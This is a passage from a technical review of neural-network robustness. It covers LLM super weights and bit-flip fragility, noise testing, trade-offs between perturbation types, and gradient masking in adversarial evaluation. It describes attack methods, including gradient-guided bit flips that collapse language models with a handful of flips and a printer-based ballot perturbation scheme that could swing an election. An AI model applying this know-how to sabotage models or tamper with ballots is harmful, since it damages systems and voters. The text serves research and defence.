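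Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, flipped bits in weights stored as 8-bit integers, which have no exponent bits. They counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity, which is higher the worse it predicts text, exceeded 100. In each of 1,000 trials, every bit had a 0.03 per cent chance of flipping. This flipped about 15.7 million bits per trial in Qwen2.5-7B, yet the model collapsed in only 3.4 per cent of trials. Llama-2-7B collapsed in 0.1 per cent. When a search guided by the gradient chose the bits, between 2 and 18 flips were enough to collapse each of the eight models they tested.

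Both results make sense if a very small number of bits are critical. Suppose that any one of 115 bits, out of roughly 52 billion in Qwen2.5-7B, could cause a collapse on its own. With a 0.03 per cent chance of flipping each bit, about 3.4 per cent of trials would flip at least one of the 115. The estimate is crude because some collapses may need several flips together, but Liu and Chen did trace collapses in a smaller model, OPT-125M, to single bits.

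The most extreme case comes from *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers set a single weight in Llama-7B, which they call a "super weight", to zero. The model's average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1 to 35.1 per cent, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.7 to 1,211. When they instead removed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than the super weight, average accuracy fell only to 69.2 per cent.

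Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models by removing one to six weights from each. In five other models, they removed the two largest weights from one type of matrix and found no measurable effect, so size alone doesn't identify a super weight. Subramanian and colleagues did not search those five models for the unusual activations that super weights produce, so the models may still have some.

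How bad the damage looks also depends on the test. After Subramanian and colleagues removed two weights from OLMo-7B, its perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions with four options fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent. A model may still rank four answers fairly well when it can no longer write a coherent sentence.

### Why those weights matter

If damage changes a weight by $\Delta W$, the output of its layer changes by $a\,\Delta W$, where $a$ is the activation that the weight multiplies. The same damage therefore changes the output more where the activation is large. In OPT-125M, the critical bits that Liu and Chen traced all belonged to weights that multiply the same activation. That activation reached a magnitude of about 6, while its neighbours mostly stayed below 0.2.

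Liu and Chen tested this explanation by spreading the large activations over many others. If $X$ holds the activations, $W$ the weights and $Q$ is a rotation matrix, then

$$XW = (XQ)(Q^{\top}W),$$

so a model that uses the rotated activations and weights gives the same outputs, apart from rounding. After the rotation, no random trial caused a collapse in any of the four models that they tested this way, and the guided search needed at least 79 flips in each of the eight. This suggests that the rare random collapses and the targeted ones have a common cause. It also means that two models can behave almost identically on every input and differ greatly in how much damage they tolerate.

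Super weights also involve an extreme activation, but they help to create it. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds to those numbers. In Llama-7B, the super weight is in an early layer and multiplies an already large activation. The layer adds the result to one position in the list, and the huge value persists through the later layers. Removing the super weight shrinks this value by 75 per cent. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) describes the same process in Llama-2-7B, where one unit responds strongly to the first token and passes its signal to a few positions in the list. The super weight that Yu and colleagues had found in that model connects this unit to one of those positions.

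The model seems to use the huge value to control attention, the step in which each token collects information from earlier ones. The shares of attention must add up to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that the huge activation makes the first token look almost the same in every text, and that parts of the model learn to send their attention there. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that such activations do not form when the model has explicit adjustable constants for this purpose. The fragility may therefore be a side effect of the architecture, which leaves the model to build a constant out of a few ordinary weights.

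Losing the huge activation explains only part of the damage. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but restored the activation by hand, the model recovered about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy. They also found that removing the weight makes the model more likely to predict very common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4 per cent, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0 per cent.

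Not every model seems to have super weights. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) looked for them in a few mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their subnetworks, or "experts". Only a Qwen3 model lost the ability to write coherent text. Wesel suspects that training usually spreads the work more evenly across experts, but did not test this. The weights Wesel found were in three experts, and the two sign flips that disabled Qwen3-30B-A3B in Galil and colleagues' experiment were in two of those experts.

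Average damage can be a poor guide to where such weak points are. When Huang and colleagues disturbed activations at random, errors in the last three or four layers did the most harm, because later layers corrected many of the errors introduced earlier. Yet the super weights whose removal causes a collapse are mostly in early layers. The comparison is loose, since one experiment disturbed activations and the other removed weights, but a developer who relied on the average results might protect the last layers and miss most of the super weights.

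### What random tests can establish

Random tests remain the right choice for sensor noise, most memory faults and other disturbances that nobody chooses. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, add Gaussian noise to the numerical inputs of a whole test set, compute the average squared error $E_\sigma$, and repeat this with fresh noise. The parameter $\sigma$ is the size of the noise relative to the normal spread of each input. Their measure is the smallest $\theta$ for which

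$$\Pr(E_\sigma \le \theta) \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

with $\alpha = 0.05$ in their experiments. A low $\theta$ means that the average error will very probably stay low under noise of that size. The method needs no gradient, so gradient masking does not affect it.

The test covered five small data sets. For handwritten digits, $\theta$ reached twice the noise-free error at $\sigma = 0.15$. For breast cancer records it reached that level at $\sigma = 0.30$, and for heart disease records it was still below it at $\sigma = 1$. But the ratio makes models that are poor to begin with look more robust. The heart disease network's error without noise was almost eight times the digit network's, so it had less room to get worse.

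The bound does not limit the error on the worst draw. $E_\sigma$ is also an average over the test set, so a few inputs could fail on every draw and barely affect it.

Noise tests can still provide some evidence about the worst case. Where the boundary is nearly flat, the typical random distance is proportional to $r$, so training that moves the boundary away from the data improves robustness to both random and worst-case perturbations. In the small-image example, doubling $r$ to 1 would cut the error rate under noise of length 10 from 0.3 per cent to about 1.5 in 100 million. A tester can also use the error rate to estimate $r$. An error rate of 0.3 per cent at that noise level implies a boundary 2.77 standard deviations away, which is $2.77 \times 0.18 = 0.5$. If a network often fails under mild noise, much smaller harmful perturbations very probably exist.

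Passing a noise test is weak evidence about the worst case. After $n$ random draws without an error, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the error probability under that noise is below about $3/n$. To infer from this how far the image is from the nearest error, the tester has to assume that the decision boundary is nearly flat. A small pocket of errors close to the image would make that inference wrong.

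Even without such a pocket, errors can take up almost none of the volume being tested. Consider all perturbations of the small image up to length 1, again with the boundary at 0.5. The harmful ones all fit inside a ball of radius $\sqrt{1 - 0.5^2} = 0.87$. In 3,072 dimensions, that ball has $0.75^{1536}$ times the volume of the ball of radius 1, which is less than $10^{-191}$. No feasible number of random draws from the larger ball would find an error, yet one step along the gradient reaches one. Ruling out such errors requires mathematical verification.

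## Robustness to one kind of change and failure under another

A network trained to resist one set of perturbations will also be given inputs changed in other ways. Researchers have found that the training can make the network more robust to these other changes than ordinary training would, make no difference, or make it less robust.

### Fine noise and coarse image structure

An image can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture and carry its large areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves carry edges, texture and grain. Most of a photograph's content lies in the low frequencies. Random noise is equally strong at every frequency, so relative to the photograph it mainly disturbs the fine detail. Fog and changes in contrast mostly disturb the coarse structure.

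*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) uses this difference to explain an earlier result on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Training with Gaussian noise or adversarial examples made classifiers more robust to noise and many kinds of blur, but less robust to fog and contrast changes. Under the most severe contrast change, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.66 to 55.29 per cent.

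Ordinary networks rely heavily on fine detail. On ImageNet, a network could reach 50 per cent accuracy from high-frequency patterns that people can barely see. Perturbations easily overwrite such patterns, so both kinds of robust training make a network rely more on coarse structure. To test this explanation, Yin and colleagues added noise of a fixed total size, confined to different frequencies. The robustly trained networks did far better than the ordinary network under high-frequency noise, but they had more than twice its error rate under noise at the lowest frequencies.

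Frequency does not seem to be the whole explanation, because training with low-frequency noise can fail to protect against fog. When Yin and colleagues trained a network with random noise that matched the typical strength of fog at each frequency, accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.29 to 46.26 per cent, although the network became more robust to individual low-frequency waves. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) points out that such noise destroys the natural statistics of an image, which real fog may not do. AutoAugment, a more varied mix of image transformations that its designers chose to raise ordinary accuracy, improved robustness to nearly every corruption. The trade-off therefore seems to come from training on a narrow kind of perturbation, and developers can avoid much of it.

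Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, found a similar pattern with more realistic changes. They perturbed the activations of BigGAN, a network that generates photographs. Perturbing early layers alters coarse features, such as the shape of a building, and perturbing late layers alters fine ones, such as the texture of a brick. They allowed increasingly large perturbations until the classifier gave a chosen wrong label, and five people judged whether the picture still showed the original object. The table gives the average size of perturbation needed to produce the wrong label, so higher numbers mean more robustness.

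| Classifier (all ResNet-50) | Early layers (coarse changes) | Late layers (fine changes) | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| Adversarial training, $\ell_2$ | 33 | 141 | 36 |
| Adversarial training, $\ell_\infty$ | 29 | 102 | 35 |

Adversarial training made the networks much easier to fool with coarse changes. It still helped overall, since an attacker who could alter every layer needed perturbations about eight times as large. The adversarially trained networks may be easier to fool with coarse changes partly because they are weaker classifiers. The two had an ordinary accuracy of only 55 to 58 per cent, against 76 per cent for the network trained without adversarial training.

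### Norm balls that conflict

Even two norm balls can demand different features. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove this for a simple artificial task. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input consists of $d+1$ numbers:

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad x_1, \dots, x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1), \qquad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

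The number $x_0$ is a strong clue to the label. Each of the other numbers is almost pure noise, but their sum also predicts the label well. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\alpha = 3$, for example, $\eta$ is 0.03. The sum is then about $300y$, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label 99.9 per cent of the time.

Suppose an attacker can change each number by up to $2\eta = 0.06$, which is an $\ell_\infty$ ball. The attacker cannot change the sign of $x_0$ but can move the sum by 600, from about 300 to about $-300$, so a classifier that uses the sum almost always fails. If the attacker is instead limited to a total change of 2, which is an $\ell_1$ ball, they can turn $x_0$ from 1 to $-1$ but can change the sum by at most 2.

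Using both clues does not help. Take a positive example and let the $\ell_1$ attacker reverse $x_0$. Then take a negative example and let the $\ell_\infty$ attacker raise each weak clue by 0.06. The two results follow exactly the same distribution, in which $x_0$ looks negative and the rest looks positive, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. If $R_1$ and $R_\infty$ are the error rates under the two attacks, every classifier must satisfy

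$$R_1 + R_\infty \ge 1.$$

The average error is therefore at least 50 per cent, which a classifier could match by always giving the same answer. Tramèr and Boneh prove a nearly identical result for $\ell_\infty$ noise combined with small rotations and shifts. They say that their task is much simpler than tasks with real data and may not show what is possible on those.

The conflict was milder on real photographs. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified no images correctly under either an $\ell_\infty$ attack ($\varepsilon = 4/255$) or an $\ell_1$ attack. Adversarial training against $\ell_\infty$ raised accuracy to 71.0 per cent under that attack and about 19 per cent under $\ell_1$. Training against $\ell_1$ raised it to 66.2 per cent under $\ell_1$ and 53.4 per cent under $\ell_\infty$. Training against either attack therefore gave some protection against the other, but less than training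 against the other directly.

Tramèr and Boneh observed the conflict when they trained one network on the more damaging of the two attacks for each image. The network withstood both attacks on 61.1 per cent of the test images. Without any conflict, it could have withstood both on as many as 66.2 per cent, the score of the network trained against $\ell_1$ alone.

Attackers can also combine perturbations. Another network, trained against both $\ell_\infty$ noise and rotations with shifts, was 65.7 per cent accurate when the attacker had to choose one of them for each image. When the attacker could combine weaker versions of both, accuracy fell to 56.0 per cent. For handwritten digits, it fell from 83.8 to 62.6 per cent. Robustness to each perturbation separately is therefore weak evidence of robustness to both together.

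### Changes that should alter the answer

A robust classifier must give the same label to every input in the set $S$ around an image, which is sensible only if the correct label is also the same throughout $S$. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, changed only 20 pixels to turn a 3 from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, into what people read as a 5. A network that has learned to ignore changes of that size still labels the altered image a 3.

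Let $\varepsilon^*$ be the size of the smallest change that turns an image into a different digit. A network whose label stays constant beyond $\varepsilon^*$ must misclassify the new digit. A network whose label stays constant only within a smaller radius avoids this error but can still fail under larger changes that people would hardly notice. If pixel distance matched human perception, a radius just below $\varepsilon^*$ would avoid both errors. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that matches perception is as hard as solving the classification task.

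They took 100 test digits and searched for small changes that would alter what people saw. Their program found the most similar training image of another digit, allowing for slight rotations and shifts, and moved the test image towards it. Forty people then labelled the results. When the program could change only a limited number of pixels, at least 70 per cent of the people agreed on a new label for 55 of the 100 digits. When it could instead change any pixel by up to 0.3 (an $\ell_\infty$ limit), on a scale where black and white differ by 1, that many agreed on a new label for 21. The next table shows how often each network's label matched people's, counting only images that people read as a new digit.

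| Type of change | Ordinary network | Trained against $\ell_\infty$ (0.3) | Trained against $\ell_2$ (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few pixels | 80% | 56% | 27% |
| $\ell_\infty$, up to 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 5% |
| $\ell_\infty$, up to 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 19% |

All three networks labelled 99 per cent of the unmodified digits correctly, so the difference did not show up in ordinary test accuracy. The $\ell_\infty$ rows are based on few images, but a further experiment supports them. Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks against increasingly large perturbations, and agreement with people fell as the training radius grew. Even networks trained with a radius below 0.1 did worse on these images than an undefended one. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already reported a similar gap, with 38 per cent accuracy for a robust classifier and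 54 per cent for the baseline.

Mathematical verification does not prevent the error. For one published network, a proof guaranteed at least 87 per cent accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 0.4. On 100 images the program altered within this limit, the network kept the original label 96 per cent of the time but agreed with people only 63 per cent of the time. On 50 images one of the researchers altered by hand, it agreed with people 12 per cent of the time. The proof is correct, but the accuracy it guarantees is measured against the original labels, which people no longer accepted for many of the altered images.

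Training allows this because the data contain no examples that would penalise it. MNIST digits are centred and upright, and images of different digits are rarely so close together. The data also contain features that are too robust. For instance, the number of bright pixels helps to predict an 8 in MNIST and survives $\ell_\infty$ changes of 0.4, but has little to do with what makes a figure an 8. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data made such features less useful and improved agreement with people. But networks trained this way against large perturbations still agreed with people less than the undefended network did.

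For colour photographs, the danger depends on the perturbation radius. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a change of 16/255 made a picture of a cat look like a shower curtain, and other work in which changes of 32/255 could turn one CIFAR-10 class into another. Some defences already aim for robustness at a radius of 32/255. Such errors are probably much rarer at the more common radius of 8/255.

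### Adversarial training and misleading backgrounds

Adversarial training does little to stop the cow classifier from using grass, and Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that it can even make such a classifier rely on the background more. They consider a linear model that predicts $y$ as $\theta \cdot x$. Under the worst perturbation, its squared error is

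$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \big(y - \theta \cdot (x+\delta)\big)^2 = \big(|y - \theta \cdot x| + \varepsilon \|\theta\|_q\big)^2, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

The attack thus adds a penalty for large weights, and the form of the penalty depends on the attack's norm. Suppose the animal's shape and the grass each supply a number equal to $y$ in the training photographs. A model then makes the same predictions with a weight of 1 on shape or a weight of one half on each. For $\ell_2$ attacks, the penalty uses the Euclidean length of the weights, which is 1 in the first case and 0.71 in the second, so training favours using the grass as well. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the penalty uses the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 in both cases. But if the grass supplies a number three times as large, a weight of one third on grass alone is enough, and the penalty favours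 using the grass instead of the shape.

Moayeri and colleagues then compared 20 adversarially trained ResNets with ordinary ones. In one test, they pasted objects onto backgrounds from either other images of the same class or random images. A network that relies more on the background loses more accuracy when the background comes from a random image instead of one of the same class. Nine of the ten networks trained against $\ell_2$ attacks had a larger drop than the ordinary network, but only five of the ten trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks did. In the most extreme case they describe, a ResNet-50 lost 18.9 per cent of its accuracy, while the ordinary version lost 9.7 per cent.

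A second test used images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Breaking the usual pairing of bird and background hurt all ten $\ell_2$-trained networks more than it hurt the ordinary ones, but the same was true of only six of the ten $\ell_\infty$-trained networks. The evidence is therefore strong for $\ell_2$ training and weak for $\ell_\infty$ training, much as the linear model predicts.

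The harm also depended on the type of shift. Adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy, so Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's accuracy on shifted images by its accuracy on ImageNet. Under the blur and noise of ImageNet-C, which leave the background in place, this ratio was about the same for all networks. On ObjectNet, it was lower for the adversarially trained networks. ObjectNet changes viewpoints and rotations as well as backgrounds, so backgrounds may explain only part of the difference.

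*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) narrows the claim. It shows theoretically that $\ell_\infty$ perturbations can reduce reliance on the misleading feature when that feature is only moderately correlated with the label, or when the genuine feature is easier to learn. If the misleading feature is both strongly correlated with the label and easier to learn, as grass may be for cows, the perturbations can still do harm. The paper's experiments confirm the theory only for linear classifiers on artificial data with two features, because it is hard to measure how easy a feature is to learn in real images.

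### A slightly stronger shift

Robustness can also break down when the same kind of change gets stronger. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, added Gaussian noise to MNIST digits in ten equal steps. They trained networks on clean digits and digits with the mildest noise, using ordinary training and more than 20 methods meant to improve performance under distribution shift. For each method, they picked the three networks, out of 20, that did best at the fourth step. The table shows how these networks performed as the noise increased further. Mixup trains networks on blends of images.

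| Training method and network | Step 4 (noise 0.32) | Step 5 (noise 0.40) | Step 6 (noise 0.48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, small network | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% |
| Mixup, small network | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |
| Ordinary, ResNet-50 | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| Mixup, ResNet-50 | 85.4% | 49.2% | 26.6% |

Stronger noise destroys information, so some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. But at step 5 the small networks trained with Mixup still classified 84.1 per cent of the digits correctly, compared with 47.7 per cent for the ordinary small networks, so the noise had not made the digits unreadable. On ResNet-50, however, Mixup did much worse than ordinary training.

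Networks that did best under mild noise were often significantly worse than others under strong noise, so a developer who tests at only one noise level may choose the wrong network. Li and colleagues compared the image regions that mattered most to an ordinary network and to one produced by the method that performed best under the strongest noise. The ordinary network relied on small local details, which predict the digit well until noise obscures them, while the other relied more on the overall shape.

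Testing only under strong shifts can also miss failures under milder ones. In some tasks, training on strongly shifted images made networks robust to every milder shift, but in others it helped little and could even lower accuracy under milder shifts. *CNS-Bench* (2025) therefore tests more than 40 ImageNet classifiers on shifts that increase gradually. A single average would hide the difference between a classifier that fails at every level of snow and one that fails only when the snow is heavy.

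### Evidence that robustness transfers broadly

The best evidence for broad transfer comes from very large training runs. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, learned to match images with captions from the web and can classify photographs without further training. Two earlier defences, TeCoA and FARE, briefly fine-tuned a trained CLIP on adversarial versions of ImageNet photographs. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) instead used adversarial training from the start, on about a billion web images, to produce a model called ΔCLIP. The attacks in the table are $\ell_\infty$ attacks with $\varepsilon = 4/255$.

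| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Sketches | ImageNet, attacked | ObjectNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 76.6% | 71.7% | 61.0% | 0% | 0% |
| TeCoA | 74.9% | 39.6% | 54.2% | 42.5% | 13.1% |
| FARE | 70.8% | 43.9% | 56.7% | 35.4% | 9.7% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 63.3% | 68.3% | 60.0% | 42.9% |

TeCoA kept almost all of CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet but lost a large part of it on ObjectNet. A developer who tested only on ImageNet and against the attack would have missed this loss. Wang, Xie and colleagues suspect that brief fine-tuning on a small data set causes overfitting. Measuring how much the attacks contributed would require comparing TeCoA with a copy of CLIP fine-tuned on the same photographs without attacks.

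ΔCLIP avoided most of this loss and beat CLIP on sketches. It was also far more robust to the attack on both sets of photographs. These results are good evidence that one network can combine adversarial robustness with high accuracy under several natural shifts. They do not show that adversarial training improved accuracy under shift, because ΔCLIP is larger than the CLIP model in the table and learned from different data. Adversarial training often requires five to ten times more computation, which explains why the earlier defences relied on brief fine-tuning.

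Large-scale training without attacks gives less dependable protection. When Li and colleagues adapted CLIP to new tasks, it often reached excellent accuracy on unshifted images, but a very mild shift of a kind rare in its original training data could reduce its accuracy more than that of networks trained from scratch. Further training on that shift made it much more robust. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) likewise found that large pretrained models did well on data sets with controlled shifts but were often less effective on real-world data sets. Models handled misleading correlations worse than the other shifts, even when several of the other shifts were combined.

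How well robustness transfers also depends on a network's architecture and pretraining. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks on six data sets, always against $\ell_\infty$ attacks with $\varepsilon = 4/255$, and also tested them on $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks and 11 common corruptions. Across 7,200 measurements, convolutional networks with ordinary supervised pretraining on large data sets often did best. Starting from an adversarially pretrained network was clearly better when computing power was limited, but the benefit shrank for larger networks. Every network had some form of robust fine-tuning, so the results can help developers choose between robust networks but cannot show what robust training makes worse compared with ordinary training.

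### Training against several kinds of change

Even when developers train against every type of change they expect, a stable overall robust accuracy can hide a loss against one type of attack. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) combined norm-ball attacks with 18 semantic attacks, which alter an image in more meaningful ways. Giving the norm-ball attacks more weight improved robustness to them and reduced the emphasis on the semantic attacks, while overall robust accuracy stayed about the same.

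*S2O* (2026) uses a stricter score, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under all three attacks ($\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$). This score cannot exceed the accuracy under the most damaging attack, so strength against one attack cannot make up for weakness against another. The paper adds a constraint on the network's weights to an existing joint training method, which gave the best result to date on CIFAR-10 at two settings of the attack sizes.

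Progress toward robustness across attack strengths has been slow, however. According to *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), redesigned training objectives offer only marginal gains over plain adversarial training. Larger networks and combinations of several networks have shown more promise, but the paper describes them as too computationally intensive for practical use.

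There is also no reliable substitute for testing each kind of change. *Models Out of Line* (2022) compared many models and shifts and found that no single measure, including ordinary accuracy, predicted robustness across all of them. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) described a close relation between accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data, but explicitly excluded adversarial attacks, because ordinary training gives a network almost no robustness to them however accurate it becomes.

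## Training that defeats the test: masked gradients and catastrophic overfitting

Gradient masking makes FGSM and PGD fail to find errors that the network still makes. A defence in front of the network can cause it, and so can ordinary rounding in the computer's arithmetic. Adversarial training can also cause it, when the network adapts to the particular attack that generates its training images.

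### How an attack loses its gradient

Suppose a developer tries to protect a classifier $f$ by rounding every pixel value to one of 16 evenly spaced levels. If $g$ is the rounding step, the defended classifier is $f(g(x))$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)), y\big) = g'(x)\,\nabla_z L\big(f(z), y\big)\Big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

As a pixel value rises, its rounded value stays constant and then jumps, so $g'$ is zero almost everywhere. This makes the whole gradient zero, so PGD never changes the image. The classifier labels the original image correctly, and the tester counts that image as robust. Yet the levels are 17 steps apart on the 255-step scale, so a change of 8 steps can push almost any pixel to a neighbouring level. The classifier still makes errors on perturbed images, and the rounding may even magnify the perturbation. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes the same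 effect in quantised networks, which use low-precision numbers to save memory.

Other defences leave a nonzero gradient that is no use to an attacker. If the loss surface is jagged, the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. If the defence crops or blurs each image at random, the gradient is correct for one random draw and may be wrong for the next.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) is the best-known paper on this problem. It proposed keeping the real defence when computing the classifier's output, but replacing the defence's derivative with that of a smooth substitute. The simplest substitute returns its input unchanged, so $g'(x)$ is replaced by 1 and the attack has a usable gradient again. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. A transfer attack avoids the defence's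 gradient by computing the perturbation on another network, such as an undefended copy.

Many defences have failed once attackers adapted to them. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) recounts two cases. In 2017, one group argued that JPEG compression was a very effective defence, and another bypassed it by making the compression differentiable. In 2022, a third group proposed cleaning images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. A year later, researchers broke this defence and offered an improved version, but they tested it only with the attack that had broken the original.

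The same mistake has since appeared in research on privacy. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) examines defences against attackers who try to reconstruct a network's training data. Some defences altered the gradients that the attacks rely on, and their designers kept testing them with fixed attacks. After simple changes, the attacks recovered substantially more of the data.

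### Warning signs and stronger attacks

A tester can often detect a failed attack by comparing it with a weaker one. PGD searches the same set of perturbations as FGSM more thoroughly, so it should find at least as many errors. If FGSM finds more, the gradients PGD follows along the way are probably misleading.

An attack that uses the gradient should also beat one that doesn't. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with SPSA, which estimates the slope from the loss at randomly chosen nearby points. SPSA was the weaker attack on every model except one called Laplace RFC, which the paper therefore lists as having masked gradients. *Fluently Lying* (2026) uses transfer attacks for the comparison instead. These hardly affected the object detector it studied, while attacks using the detector's own gradient did a lot of damage, which is evidence against masking.

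Increasing the perturbation size is another way to check an attack. At $\varepsilon = 255/255$, an attacker can turn any image into any other, so a working attack should reduce the accuracy of any useful classifier to zero. If accuracy stays well above zero, or rises as $\varepsilon$ increases, the attack is failing.

Passing these checks does not rule out masking, because all the attacks in a comparison may fail for the same reason. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the literature, finds no single procedure that deals with masking in every kind of system. It also cites evidence that some settings of TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, cause masking, which can make the trained models look more robust than they are.

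Researchers therefore usually report accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed collection of attacks that Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. It needs no tuning, and one of its attacks does not use the gradient. But a fixed collection cannot suit every defence. In an adaptive attack, the tester studies how a defence works and designs an attack against it, for instance by choosing a different loss or a better stand-in.

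### Zero gradients without any defence

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found masked gradients in networks that nobody had tried to defend. They trained classifiers to decide whether a bubble on a ballot paper was blank or marked. When they attacked some of the networks with PGD, the gradient was exactly zero.

The cause was the precision of the arithmetic. A classifier turns its scores $z_1$ and $z_2$ into probabilities with the softmax function,

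$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2}},$$

and the gradient of the usual loss with respect to the scores is $p - y$, where $y = (1, 0)$ for a marked bubble. For one marked image, the scores were 49.2 and −48.6. The probability of "blank" is then about $3 \times 10^{-43}$, which the computer rounded to zero. That made $p$ equal to $y$, so the gradient was zero in the last layer and in every layer before it. A very similar image had scores of 18.5 and −18.1, and a "blank" probability of about $10^{-16}$. This is also tiny, but PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so any number other than zero is enough.

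Mahmood and colleagues solved the problem by attacking the difference between the two scores instead of the usual loss. The gradient of this difference does not shrink as the network becomes more confident. The table shows the accuracy of two copies of a small network, ResNet-20, under APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. One copy was trained only on clearly blank or filled bubbles, and the other also on ambiguous marks.

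| Training images and loss used by the attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear marks, usual loss | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear marks, score difference | 100% | 100% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Ambiguous marks added, usual loss | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| Ambiguous marks added, score difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the usual loss, the first network appeared to withstand even an attacker who could replace the whole image. The second seemed to become more robust as the perturbations grew. Both results are signs of masking, but some of the measured robustness can still be real when masking is present. The network that learned from clear marks kept its full accuracy at 8/255 under both attacks.

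Starting PGD from a random point does not reliably fix the problem, because the gradient can become zero again after the first step. Lower-precision number formats can make the problem worse, but it also occurs with standard 32-bit numbers. Mahmood and colleagues did not test 64-bit numbers.

Small errors in robust accuracy could change the result of an election. Mahmood and colleagues give the example of a race with a 2-point margin in which 12 per cent of voters make no choice. A compromised printer adds a perturbation to the trailing candidate's bubble on every ballot, and the scanner reads a tenth of these bubbles as marked. If 30 per cent of the voters whose ballots then show two votes submit them anyway, the margin shifts by 2.5 points and the trailing candidate wins. A robust accuracy of 90 per cent would not prevent this. In physical tests, printing and scanning destroyed much of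 the perturbation, though some of the classifiers remained vulnerable.

### Real and apparent robustness in compression defences

Räber and colleagues tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classification. They attacked a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with ten steps of PGD at 4/255, using three gradients: the true gradient through the defence, one from the classifier alone, and one from a smooth network trained to imitate the defence.

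| Defence | No attack | Classifier's gradient only | True gradient | Imitation's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 48.8% | 78.8% | 1.0% |
| JPEG | 70.3% | 65.7% | 8.7% | 5.2% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 59.8% | 35.9% | 47.6% |

Hyperprior seemed completely robust to attacks that used its true gradient, yet an attacker unaware of Hyperprior did far more damage. Räber and colleagues also replaced its gradient with random numbers and ran 400 steps of PGD. Accuracy was 79.2 per cent, compared with 78.9 per cent with the real gradient, so the real gradient was practically useless to the attacker. Attacking with the imitation's gradient exposed the errors.

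CRDR has a setting that fills in realistic detail, such as plausible leaves on a tree. Attacks on this setting worked better with the true gradient than with the imitation's, and Räber and colleagues conclude that realism makes a defence genuinely harder to attack. But the ten-step attack overstated the setting's robustness. On a sample of 5,000 images, raising the number of steps from 10 to 400 lowered accuracy from 36.1 to 19.2 per cent. A low-realism version fell from 16.2 to 7.7 per cent, so the realistic setting was still more robust.

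Some gradient masking probably remains even in the realistic version. Its loss surface was about six times as uneven as the bare classifier's, and at 16/255, attacks using the imitation's gradient sometimes worked better than attacks using the true one. Räber and colleagues also placed CRDR in front of 11 networks that were already robust, and accuracy fell every time.

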